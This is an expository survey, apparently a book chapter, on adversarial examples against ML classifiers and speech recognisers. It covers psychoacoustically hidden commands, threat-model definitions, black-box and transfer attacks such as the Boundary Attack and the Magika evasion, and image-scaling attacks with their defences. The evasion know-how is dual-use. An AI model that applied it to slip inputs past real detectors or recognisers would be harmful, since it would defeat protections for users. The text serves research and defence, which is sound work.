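Speech covers a hiss through auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. *Disappeared Command* (2022) explains that the loud sound also hides quieter sounds just before and after it. Each moment of a recording therefore has a masking threshold, a curve showing the level at each frequency below which people will not hear an added sound. Audio compression uses the same effect to discard sounds that listeners would not hear. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems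 via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) was an early attempt to hide perturbations this way. Listeners who transcribed the altered recordings wrote down only the original words.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked the Lingvo neural speech recogniser with full access to its parameters. They calculated the masking threshold for overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second. They first found a perturbation with a small L∞ norm, then dropped the limit on the norm and penalised only the parts of the perturbation that rose above the threshold. The final perturbation could therefore be larger by norm but harder to hear. The recogniser transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings as the sentences the attackers had chosen.

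To test whether people could hear the changes, Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed control questions. Each participant wore headphones, did 20 tasks of one type, and could replay the recordings freely. They compared their attack with a 2018 attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that limited only the L∞ norm.

| Question | Unaltered recording | Masked attack | 2018 attack |
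|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain noise? ("Yes") | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two sounds more natural? (Chose the original) | 50% would be chance | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two recordings identical? ("Yes") | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, but by the standard of Fazlija and colleagues, that does not prove the attack is imperceptible. When listeners could compare the recording with the original, they preferred the original in two cases out of three. The result is good evidence that masking helps, and that someone who hears a recording on its own will rarely suspect it.

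Qin and colleagues also made a version meant to survive the echoes of a simulated room. It worked about half the time, but listeners heard noise in 83% of these recordings. They reported noise in only 6% of the unaltered recordings in that round, down from 19% in an earlier one. Qin and colleagues suggest that the obviously noisy examples made the clean recordings easier to recognise, so what counts as noticeable depends partly on what the listener has just heard.

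Later listening tests give mixed results. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) used a more detailed masking model against a different recogniser and tested the attacks on 25 colleagues and friends. The masked attacks did better with these listeners than attacks that limited only the L2 norm, but the recogniser's output was further from the attackers' target sentences. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), which attacked software that removes noise from speech, 15 audio and multimedia researchers with high-quality equipment did not tell originals from altered versions significantly better than chance. Each heard only 12 pairs, however, and the paper acknowledges that a less conservative test might have found a difference. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026) tried to change a speech-quality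 model's scores without changing the quality itself, but 14 listeners rated the attacked samples clearly differently from the originals.

People can also notice a change without understanding it. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) hid voice commands in songs and played the songs through a speaker. Listeners called only 13% of the recordings normal, but they recognised fewer than 4% of the commands, even after a second hearing. An attack that people notice but can't decipher may be good enough, depending on who is listening and how they would respond.

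### What the attacker needs people to miss

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker is free to submit, which they call the action space. They distinguish five kinds.

| Action space | Does the attacker start from a given input? | Limit on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Yes | People cannot tell it from the original | No compelling case found |
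| Content-preserving perturbation | Yes | The content stays the same | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | No | It looks or sounds real to a person | Disguised face at a guarded entrance |
| Content-constrained input | No | It carries a required message or function | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | No | None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The human audience differs in each example. Viewers of the pirated match are on the attacker's side and will put up with an ugly picture. The guards at the entrance are looking for anything odd, but they have never seen the face without its disguise. No one else is watching when the thief holds a stolen phone up to a mask.

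In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that leave the input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Subtlety can help an attacker deny responsibility or keep using the same attack for longer. But if a subtle change fails, the attacker can usually try a more visible one.

Many familiar examples look weak by this test. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. A driver who alters a number plate so software misreads it still risks a person checking the photograph, so a spray that spoils the photograph would work better. A bank is likely to reverse the payment on a doctored cheque as soon as a teller compares the cheque with the amount paid.

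Hidden voice commands are a stronger candidate for an attack that must be indistinguishable from the original, since somebody in the room may hear them. Even so, Gilmer and colleagues class them as non-suspicious inputs, because the attacker can use any sound that seems innocent. A listener at home has no original recording to compare it with. People who alter their own photographs to defeat face recognition also want the result to look good, but most could accept a slight change in texture. Indistinguishability would be strictly necessary only if an observer had the original and rejected any difference. But that observer could compare the two files by computer and find even a single changed pixel, however well it was hidden from the eye.

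Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, adds that research on small perturbations can still be useful basic science about neural networks. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the norm budget began as a toy problem that was easy to score, and researchers hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the same digit-reading model that their random lines had fooled. Its designers had built it to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that altered only the background, leaving the digit plain to see, fooled it every time.

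### When the change alters the right answer

Researchers usually compare a model's output on an attacked input with the original label, assuming that a change within the budget is too small to alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can raise black to 0.4 and lower white to 0.6. This removes four-fifths of the contrast, and changes of that size are easily enough to redraw a digit.

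They call a change that wrongly alters the model's answer a sensitivity attack. An invariance attack alters the correct answer but not the model's, as when a 3 is turned into a 5 and the model still answers 3. To create such cases, their program took a test digit, looked for the closest example of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the picture towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also redrew 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of those who judged an image gave it the same new label.

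The program changed the label of 21% of digits when allowed changes of up to 0.3, and 37% when allowed up to 0.4. The hand-drawn versions at 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time. One of the models tested had been mathematically proven to keep the original correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, but agreed with people about what the altered images showed for only 63% of them, and for only 12% of the hand-drawn ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's label will stay the same, even when the image has changed enough that the label should change too.

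Greater resistance to small changes made this problem worse. Among the images that people had relabelled at the 0.4 budget, an ordinary model matched the new labels on 51%, while Binary-ABS, a model designed to be robust, matched them on 8%. No choice of ε fully solves the problem. If ε is larger than the distance to the nearest image with a different label, a model whose output is constant within ε must get that image wrong. If ε is smaller, the model may still fail on harmless changes that exceed it, such as a one-pixel shift.

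Ordinary photographs have the same problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the most robust model of its time for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. The model correctly classified 73.7% of 10,000 images under attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 images it got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

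By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of them, most raters made the same mistake as the model, because the picture now seemed to show something else. The others showed nothing clear. Leaving out all 727 raises the model's score to 79.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set, assuming people would correctly label every image the model got right. Three raters from the project are too few to settle the exact figure, but the study gives good reason to doubt that 100% is the right target for this test.

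As with the 3 redrawn as a 9, the test can mark a correct answer as wrong. If an image is still labeled "horse" but careful people now see a ship, a model that answers "ship" is right.

### When people are fooled too

A person may also mislabel a picture whose reference label has not changed. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that perturbations designed to fool neural networks increased people's error rate on images shown only briefly, for 63 milliseconds in one example cited by *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018). As a control, the experimenters flipped the perturbation before adding it, which kept its size but broke its match with the picture. The results suggested that this match increased errors beyond the effect of added noise alone. A careful viewer with more time could still supply the original label, so these images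 differ from the altered horse.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also found that subtle perturbations can influence people. Researchers dispute how much people and machines have in common here. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* argues that people can often anticipate the labels that machines give to strange images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and machines, and this fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled which images and answer options people saw. Participants who must choose between two labels may be guessing from colour.

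According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a 2023 study by Guy Gaziv and others found that images made to attack a network fool people more easily if the network had already been trained to resist small changes. *L-WISE* (2024) uses similarly small perturbations to help learners recognise the correct category more often, by strengthening its features.

Robust models do not necessarily categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using 1,008 images, each generated to make two robust models confidently disagree. Sixty people chose between the two models' answers. Each of the four models used to generate the images matched people's choices about half the time, largely because choosing one model's answer meant rejecting the other's. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust models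 that had not been used to generate the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

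## What the attacker knows and can reach

Qin and colleagues could hide sentences beneath recorded speech because they had every parameter of the recogniser and could compute its gradient. Someone trying to fool a product from outside usually has far less information. They might know what kind of model it uses but not its parameters, see only a label for each picture they upload, or get no output at all.

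Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing a model's architecture (how its layers are arranged) but not its parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses these levels in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and includes the training data in what a white-box attacker knows.

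Many papers define "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" differently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes this inconsistency as one obstacle to narrowing the gap between research on attacks and the attacks that security staff actually meet. An attacker who knows everything except the training data is "white-box" in a paper by Shan and others but "gray-box" in one by Hui and others. The "black-box" attacker of Suya and others already has models trained for the same task, while that of Co and others lacks even similar data. It is safer to list what the attacker knows than to rely on these labels, as Apruzzese and colleagues recommend.

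Fenaux and Kerschbaum compare such lists by ranking one kind of knowledge above another if the attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. Someone with the parameters can run the model to get its scores, and someone with the scores can pick the largest to get the label, but neither step works in reverse. Some kinds of knowledge can't be ranked against each other. The architecture and the scores are an example, because neither reveals the other. "Grey-box" therefore describes many different attackers rather than a single level of strength.

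### Choosing a change with less information

The toy detector from earlier gives the signal (100, 120, 140, 160) a score of 3 and flags any score above zero. A white-box attacker can read its slopes off the formula: 2, −1, 0.5 and 0.

An attacker who sees only the score can measure the slopes instead. Raising the first entry by one lifts the score from 3 to 5, so its slope is 2, and three more queries give the other slopes. Measuring one entry at a time would take 150,528 queries for a picture with that many entries, so practical attacks change many entries at once and estimate the gradient from the resulting scores.

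An attacker who sees only labels learns much less. Raising any single entry by one leaves the signal flagged, which reveals nothing about the slopes, so the attacker has to search for the point where the label changes. Changing one entry at a time, they can remove the flag by lowering the first by 1.5, raising the second by 3, or lowering the third by 6. No change to the fourth removes it. Shorter distances mean steeper slopes, so these distances reveal the gradient's direction, but the attacker needs several queries to measure each one.

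*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that a model's output labels are enough to attack large image networks. The paper's Boundary Attack starts from a picture that already gets the label the attacker wants, then moves towards the picture the attacker wants the model to misread. At each step it tries a small random change and a small move towards the destination, and keeps the result only if the label stays the same. In one run the starting picture was a Dalmatian and the destination was a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries people could clearly see a cat, with no trace of the dog, but the model still classified the picture as a Dalmatian.

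The model was right at the start of that run. At some point the reference label changed while the model's answer stayed the same, but the attack works without identifying that point. Brendel and colleagues note that "adversarial" in their procedure means only that the model's answer meets the attacker's criterion, whether or not the answer is wrong.

An attacker without access to gradients needs more queries. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, took an average of 1.2 million queries on ResNet-50 before it stopped improving, though it needed far fewer than that to find a perturbation that was hard to see. DeepFool, which uses gradients, needed about 7 runs of the model and 37 gradient calculations. The two attacks' final perturbations were similar in size. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

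Such figures may overstate how well the attacks work. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that they are less effective against real cloud services than papers suggest, and attributes this to common mistakes that exaggerate their efficiency. The number of queries is also an incomplete measure of an attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) past a detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on what they already knew about phishing.

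An attacker who can't query the target can train a surrogate, a stand-in model whose gradients they can compute, and design the attack on that. The attack often transfers to the target, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured this on Magika, a Google model that identifies a file's type, which Gmail used to send attachments to the right malware scanner. An attacker with Magika's own parameters could mislead it in 90% of cases by changing 10 bytes of a file. An attacker using a surrogate of the same design, trained on similar data from a different random start, succeeded in 35% of cases. Designing the change to fool several surrogates at once brought the success rate close to that of a white-box attack, in which the attacker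 has the target's parameters.

### Which knowledge matters most

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 recent papers on image attacks, narrowed them to 20 and compared results from nine. The results below are for ImageNet models with no special defence.

| What the attacker has | Attack success rate | Norm that limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.5% | L2 |
| Scores only | 98.5% | L0 |
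| The parameters | 96% to 100% | L∞ or L0 |
| No access to the target, but its training data and training method | 19% to 93.5% | L∞ or L0 |

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute its labels, and so can run any labels-only attack. If a white-box attack has a lower success rate than a labels-only attack, the cause must therefore be the test or the method. The success rates in the table make seeing the labels look as good as knowing everything, but the attacks had different budgets and mostly different target models, and the rates don't account for how many queries each attack used.

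The rates also include errors that the attacks didn't cause. The models attacked by the best transfer method mislabelled about 25% of unaltered photographs, and the method's 93.5% rate includes those errors. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suggest correcting for this by subtracting the square of the error rate on unaltered photographs from the square of the rate under attack, which gives 0.935² − 0.251² ≈ 0.81. A perfect attack on a model that made no errors on unaltered photographs would score 1.

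Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that the training data matters little to an attacker who has the parameters but a great deal to one who relies on transfer. On CIFAR-10, the best transfer attack with the target's training data succeeded 92.6% of the time, while one that used unrelated data succeeded 47.2% of the time. The 47.2% figure comes from a single custom-built model, and they call it unreliable. Their conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. Their better-supported finding is that most of the transfer attacks used the target's own training method to build surrogates, and the papers assumed the attacker would have it instead of listing it among the attacker's advantages.

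The differences are smaller on defended models. On CIFAR-10, the best transfer attack succeeded against them 47.5% of the time, and two white-box attacks averaged about 42%, though again on different models. The attacker had no knowledge of the defence in any of the 83 papers.

### Where the change enters

Knowing a model's parameters is of little use to an attacker who can't get the right numbers into it. An attacker can introduce a change at four points: the physical scene, the sensor, the file before preprocessing, or the array of numbers after it. A change introduced later goes through fewer steps that could weaken or remove it.

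An attacker who can write to the array can give it any values, but one who can only send a file is limited to arrays that preprocessing can produce. Suppose the software turns every photograph grey by writing the same brightness into the red, green and blue channels. Raising the red values alone might fool the model, but no file can produce the resulting array. In the earlier notation, the attacker wants the model to receive t(x) + δ, but there may be no file x′ for which t(x′) = t(x) + δ.

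A change designed for the array may fail even when some other file would work. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* passed pictures altered by four white-box attacks through a simple smoothing filter before they reached the model. The attacker knew as much about the model as before but no longer controlled what reached it, and the share of pictures with the correct label among the model's top five answers rose from 10% to as much as 89%.

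Attacking through the physical scene is harder still. In a talk for security practitioners, Hammel showed a picture of a stop sign altered so that a model classified it as a 50 speed-limit sign. When Hammel photographed the altered picture with a smartphone, the model recognised the stop sign. The same perturbation also failed on a view of the sign from a different angle. Attacks on physical objects therefore use changes that survive such variation, and these changes are usually more visible. NIST's examples include black and white stickers on road signs and printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition.

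What an attacker knows about a model and how they can reach it vary independently. An engineer may know every parameter of the face-recognition model that unlocks a building but be able to attack it only by standing in front of the building's camera. A thief with a stolen phone knows nothing about its face-recognition model but can hold anything up to the phone's camera.

### Errors that exist and errors that someone can find

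A system, a reference label for each input and a budget together determine a set E, the inputs within the budget that the system gets wrong. A second set, A, contains the inputs that a particular attacker can find and deliver. An attack succeeds if it uses an input that belongs to both sets. Giving the attacker more knowledge enlarges A but does not change E, because the definition of E does not depend on what anyone knows.

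A defence can shrink either set, and researchers have sometimes mistaken one effect for the other. Defensive distillation is a training method that makes a network's outputs so extreme that the usual gradients almost vanish. It seemed to work at first, cutting the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Brendel and colleagues then tested two distilled networks with the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Compared with attacks on ordinary networks, it needed perturbations about 8% larger in L2 norm on handwritten digits and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. The defence had only made the errors hard to find using gradients; they still existed, mostly not much further from the original inputs.

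The point of insertion affects the definition more directly, because it decides which system is under attack. Someone who writes to the array attacks the model f, while someone who sends a file attacks f∘t. If f misreads the array with raised red values, that is an error of f but not of f∘t, which can never receive that array.

Transfer shows that an input is adversarial only for a particular system. In the Magika experiment with one surrogate and 10 changed bytes, roughly a third of attempts succeeded against the target. A file that fools only the surrogate is an adversarial example for the surrogate, but for the target the same file is just a slightly edited input that it identifies correctly.

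Transfer is harder to classify under definitions that require intent. An attacker who builds a surrogate to fool a system they have never seen clearly intends that system to err. But suppose a lecturer alters a photograph to fool ResNet-50 in class, and a stranger's phone app, which the lecturer didn't know existed, later misreads it. The photograph is adversarial for the app under a definition based on error, but under one based on intent it is adversarial only for ResNet-50 until somebody submits it to the app to cause a mistake.

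### Randomness, memory and who moves first

Some systems add random noise to each input before they classify it, so they can classify the same image correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. If each attempt uses fresh noise and the system classifies a given input correctly with probability p, then the probability that N attempts are all correct is pᴺ. With p = 0.99, a hundred attempts produce at least one error about 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. An unaltered photo with the same p would be just as likely to produce an error. The value of p depends on the system and the input, and N depends on how often the attacker can try.

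Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, use the term "Nag Factor" for the advantage that a randomised defence gives an attacker who keeps trying. They tested randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It did worse than a version that used the same noise every time when an attacker kept resubmitting the same picture, even with the 100 copies per vote that the original defence used.

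Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness isn't what makes such defences work. Their evidence is mixed for DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a second model to remove it. The original version resisted attack on 88% of pictures, but with one fixed noise pattern the figure fell to 67%. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and rotating through three matched the original. True randomness may be unnecessary, but some variation between queries helped against that attack.

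A system that rotates through noise patterns has to store its position in the cycle, and other systems store much more. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first layers of Facebook's spam detector are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The verdict combines several layers and arrives after a delay, so the sender may not know what caused it.

For such systems, the answer depends on both the input x and the history h of earlier queries. A picture that would fool the system if submitted first might be blocked after 10,000 near-copies. Whether the system errs on (x, h) is still a fact about the system, but the attacker's queries change h. A labels-only attack could make the input it was looking for stop working, while an attacker who searches offline on a surrogate leaves h unchanged. So although the set E does not depend on what the attacker knows,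 it can depend on the queries the attacker made to learn it.

The system may also change because its owner responds. Gilmer and colleagues ask, for every attack, whether the attacker or the defender goes first and whether the contest repeats. If the attacker must commit to a procedure before the defender builds a model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. Most research on small perturbations assumes that the defender commits to a model first and the attacker then designs inputs for it. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that confusion about this order explains why several methods for detecting adversarial examples failed soon after publication. Those methods could recognise the output of a fixed attack, but not the output of an attack designed to evade them.

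Spammers and the owners of spam filters can always respond to each other's changes. When an owner retrains a filter, a message that used to get through may stop getting through, although neither the message nor the spammer's intentions have changed. The message is then adversarial only for the old filter.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The case for assuming a white-box attacker resembles a rule from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A design can leak without its owner noticing. NIST similarly justifies studying white-box attacks as a way to test systems against the worst case.

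The worst case, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters, sometimes occurs in practice. Google had published Magika, a component of Gmail's malware defences, and Gmail was running the same parameters when Nasr and colleagues studied it, so anyone could have computed the model's gradients. Changing just 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases, and the files still worked. With Gmail's permission, the researchers got a malicious PDF past its scanners to their own account.

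Keeping the parameters secret helps, but it protects a model less than a secret key protects a cipher. An attacker has a fair chance of succeeding with a surrogate that only resembles the target, whereas a nearly correct cipher key usually decrypts nothing useful. Nasr and colleagues therefore designed a stronger defence for defenders who keep a small set of secrets, and Google has put it into production. Against it, a well-resourced attacker has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

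Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom use gradient-based attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from one. They also examined phishing pages that a security company's detector had classified with low confidence. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a subset that looked like deliberate evasion, the attackers had used old techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

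This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare. The researchers examined only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A successful gradient attack might make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, which would exclude that page from the sample. A finished page also may not show how its maker chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the problem: "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!"

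NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, involving masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In a later fraud case, a man used wigs. Like the phishing pages, these inputs are adversarial examples by Goodfellow's definition, and their makers didn't need to know the model's parameters.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and usually can't query it. Its inputs also constrain one another. For example, a detector might receive the number of packets, the total bytes and the average packet size. Following the gradient could mean changing the average alone, which is impossible in real traffic. The paper repeats that there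 is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such a detector, but it cites Apruzzese for this, so it adds little independent support.

The two sides disagree more about what a defence is for than about the facts. A guarantee that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less, provided both can make the same changes. But Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a defence that fails against an attacker with full knowledge may still be worth having, because attackers with limited knowledge are more common. They want threat models to count the attacker's costs, including working time. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave any cost in money.

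Differences in effort also explain why attackers might use gradients against one system but not another. Nasr and colleagues accept that attackers have rarely used gradients because something easier was usually available. For Gmail, misleading the small public model that chose the scanner was easier than writing malware that a specialised scanner wouldn't recognise.

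## How preprocessing decides which changes count

Two systems can use the same model and still err on different inputs because they preprocess those inputs differently.

### One model in two systems

Let the signal be x = (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4), which could be the brightness of four pixels in a row. The model takes two numbers and outputs A if the first is larger, otherwise B. System 1 averages the first two values and the last two, then passes the two averages to the model. System 2 passes only the first value of each pair. Both turn x into (0.6, 0.4), so both output A.

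The changes δ₁ = (−0.15, +0.15, +0.15, −0.15) and δ₂ = (−0.15, −0.15, +0.15, +0.15) are equally large by all three norms. Each has an L∞ norm of 0.15, an L2 norm of 0.3 and four changed entries.

| Signal | System 1 (averages) | System 2 (keeps the first) |
|---|---|---|
| x = (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4), answer A | (0.6, 0.4), answer A |
| x + δ₁ = (0.45, 0.75, 0.55, 0.25) | (0.6, 0.4), answer A | (0.45, 0.55), answer B |
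| x + δ₂ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55) | (0.45, 0.55), answer B | (0.45, 0.55), answer B |

The first change cancels out within each pair, so the model in system 1 receives the same numbers as before. System 2 discards the entries that would have cancelled the change, so its model receives different numbers.

The smallest change that alters the answer also depends on the preprocessing. System 1 returns B when the sum of the first two entries is no more than the sum of the last two. The sums are 1.2 and 0.8, and the smallest change by the L2 norm that makes them equal is to lower each of the first two entries by 0.1 and raise each of the last two by 0.1. That change has length √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.20. In system 2 only the first and third entries matter, so lowering one by 0.1 and raising the other by 0.1 is enough, with length √(2 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. An L2 budget of 0.15 therefore lets an attacker change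 system 2's answer but not system 1's. By the L∞ norm, the smallest change is 0.1 for both systems.

Deciding which answers are wrong requires a separate standard. Suppose a careful person would answer A whenever the first pair is brighter overall and B whenever the second pair is. After δ₁ the first pair is still brighter, so system 2's answer of B is an error. After δ₂ the second pair is brighter, so both systems correctly answer B. Under the error-region definition, x + δ₁ is adversarial for system 2 and x + δ₂ is adversarial for neither system. Under the prediction-change definition, x + δ₂ is adversarial for both.

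### Changes that disappear

Preprocessing sorts inputs into classes, each containing all the inputs with the same processed result. If t(x) = t(x′), then f(t(x)) = f(t(x′)) for any fixed function f. A change that stays within a class does not affect the answer, even if it is large and obvious to people. In the earlier phone photograph, for example, anything added outside the crop leaves the image in the same class.

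We can describe these classes exactly when preprocessing is linear, meaning that every output is a weighted sum of inputs. In that case t(x + δ) = t(x) + t(δ), so a change disappears if t(δ) = 0. The set of all such changes is the *null space* of t. It consists of all changes of the form (a, −a, b, −b) for system 1 and (0, a, 0, b) for system 2.

Both null spaces have two dimensions, because four numbers go in and two come out. Reducing n numbers to m always leaves a null space of at least n − m dimensions. For the phone photograph, n is 36 million and m is 150,528, so more than 99% of the independent directions for changing the photograph have no effect on the output. Rounding the results to whole brightness levels makes still more inputs produce the same output.

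Any change splits into a part at right angles to the null space and a part inside it. For system 2, δ₁ splits into (−0.15, 0, +0.15, 0), which flips the answer, and (0, +0.15, 0, −0.15), which has no effect on it. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change leaves out the second part. But people see the whole picture, including what the model never receives. An attacker can therefore replace what the model receives while people notice little, or change what people see without changing what the model receives.

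### Pictures that turn into other pictures

In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a 672 by 224 pixel picture of a sheep that became a picture of a wolf when software shrank it to an image classifier's required 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier labeled the result "White Wolf".

To make such a picture, the attacker starts with a large source picture S and a small target picture T, and looks for the change Δ that solves

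minimise ‖Δ‖₂ subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ τ,

where τ is a small tolerance for mismatches with the target. The usual resizing methods are linear apart from rounding, so a computer can solve this efficiently, one column or row at a time. The calculation involves the resizing method and the output size, which the attacker has to know or work out, but nothing about the model.

Xiao and colleagues also hid the same picture of a sheep in each of 935 photographs that showed no sheep, and sent the results to commercial image-recognition services. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most confident label for every image. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of the images as "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

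*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) showed that the attack works because many resizing methods use the pixels of a picture very unequally. In the paper's example, software shrinks a row of nine pixels with a window two pixels wide. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, and the second new pixel is a copy of the seventh. The other six have no influence. Like system 2, the method ignores most of its input, so the attacker only has to alter the pixels it uses.

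If the picture shrinks by a factor β in each direction and the window is σ pixels wide, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most (σ/β)². Shrinking the phone photograph from 3,000 pixels high to 256 gives β ≈ 11.7, so with a two-pixel window fewer than 3% of its pixels affect the result. The attacker can lower this share further by starting with a larger picture. Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people what they saw in attack pictures made for OpenCV and TensorFlow, software libraries that use fixed windows. When β exceeded 5, they failed to notice most of the hidden pictures.

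A scaling attack may change a pixel from black to white, which far exceeds the usual L∞ budgets, but the attack is hard to see because the altered pixels are few and scattered.

### Safer ways to shrink a picture

The remedy is therefore to scale with a method that uses every pixel. Area scaling divides the picture into blocks and weights all the pixels in a block equally when averaging them, as system 1 does with its pairs. Pillow, the imaging library that PyTorch has traditionally used, widens its window as the shrinking factor grows, except in its crudest mode, which copies single pixels. When Quiring and colleagues attacked Pillow's two common smoothing methods, participants spotted the hidden picture every time.

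If a scaling method copies single pixels, an attacker can change one pixel of the resized image by c by changing one original pixel by c. Area scaling averages a block of β² original pixels, so the block must change by c on average. The smallest such change has an L2 norm of c√(β²) = cβ. At a scaling factor of 8, the attacker therefore needs a change with eight times the L2 norm required when single pixels are copied. The four-number example has blocks of two, so its distances, 0.20 and 0.14, differ by a factor of √2.

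Quiring and colleagues then designed attacks specifically for area scaling. The attacked images always shrank to the picture the attacker wanted, but the attacks overwrote so much of the source that parts of that picture were visible at full size in every case, even with the best-matched pairs of source and target.

Area scaling can leave traces of a failed attack in the small picture, and these can confuse the model. Quiring and colleagues' other defence takes each pixel that the resizing method will use and replaces it with the median of its neighbours, leaving out neighbours that the method also uses. With this filter, the model returned to its original answer for at least 99.6% of attack pictures. An attacker who knew about the filter began to succeed only when they could alter about 40% of the pixels around each point, and altering 20% already left obvious marks.

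Scaling attacks also leave a regular pattern, because the altered pixels lie at fixed intervals. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, used the sizes of the large and small pictures to calculate where this pattern should appear in the frequency spectrum, which describes a picture as a mix of fine and coarse waves. Looking for it there detected every attack that replaced the whole picture. This check failed against attackers who knew about it and adapted, but a second check, which compares the pixels themselves, remained effective.

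These defences do not stop ordinary adversarial examples. Under area scaling, an attacker can shift the model's input by a few brightness levels by changing every pixel in each block by that amount. Averaging preserves the change, so its L∞ norm stays the same. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) reports that most scaling defences fail when an attack targets the resizing and the model together. It also reports that ordinary attacks that rely only on a system's outputs become much more effective when they exploit weak resizing.

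### When the model is right about the wrong picture

A hidden wolf poses a problem for the definitions, because the model receives a picture of a wolf and labels it "wolf". *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) measured how complete the reversal can be. Lohn combined 1,000 ImageNet photographs in pairs, hiding a 299-pixel square picture in each 2,000-pixel square one. The attack targeted Inception, a classifier that takes 299-pixel squares, and used TensorFlow's default resizing. VGG16, another classifier, takes 224-pixel squares. The antialiasing setting makes resizing use many more pixels.

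| Share of answers that match... | Inception, default | Inception, antialiasing | VGG16, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| the large picture, which people see | 0.2% | 82.1% | 34.3% |
| the small hidden picture | 86.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Inception classified 86.9% of unaltered photographs correctly. Under attack, it was almost as accurate when scored against the images it received after preprocessing, but almost always wrong when scored against the images people saw.

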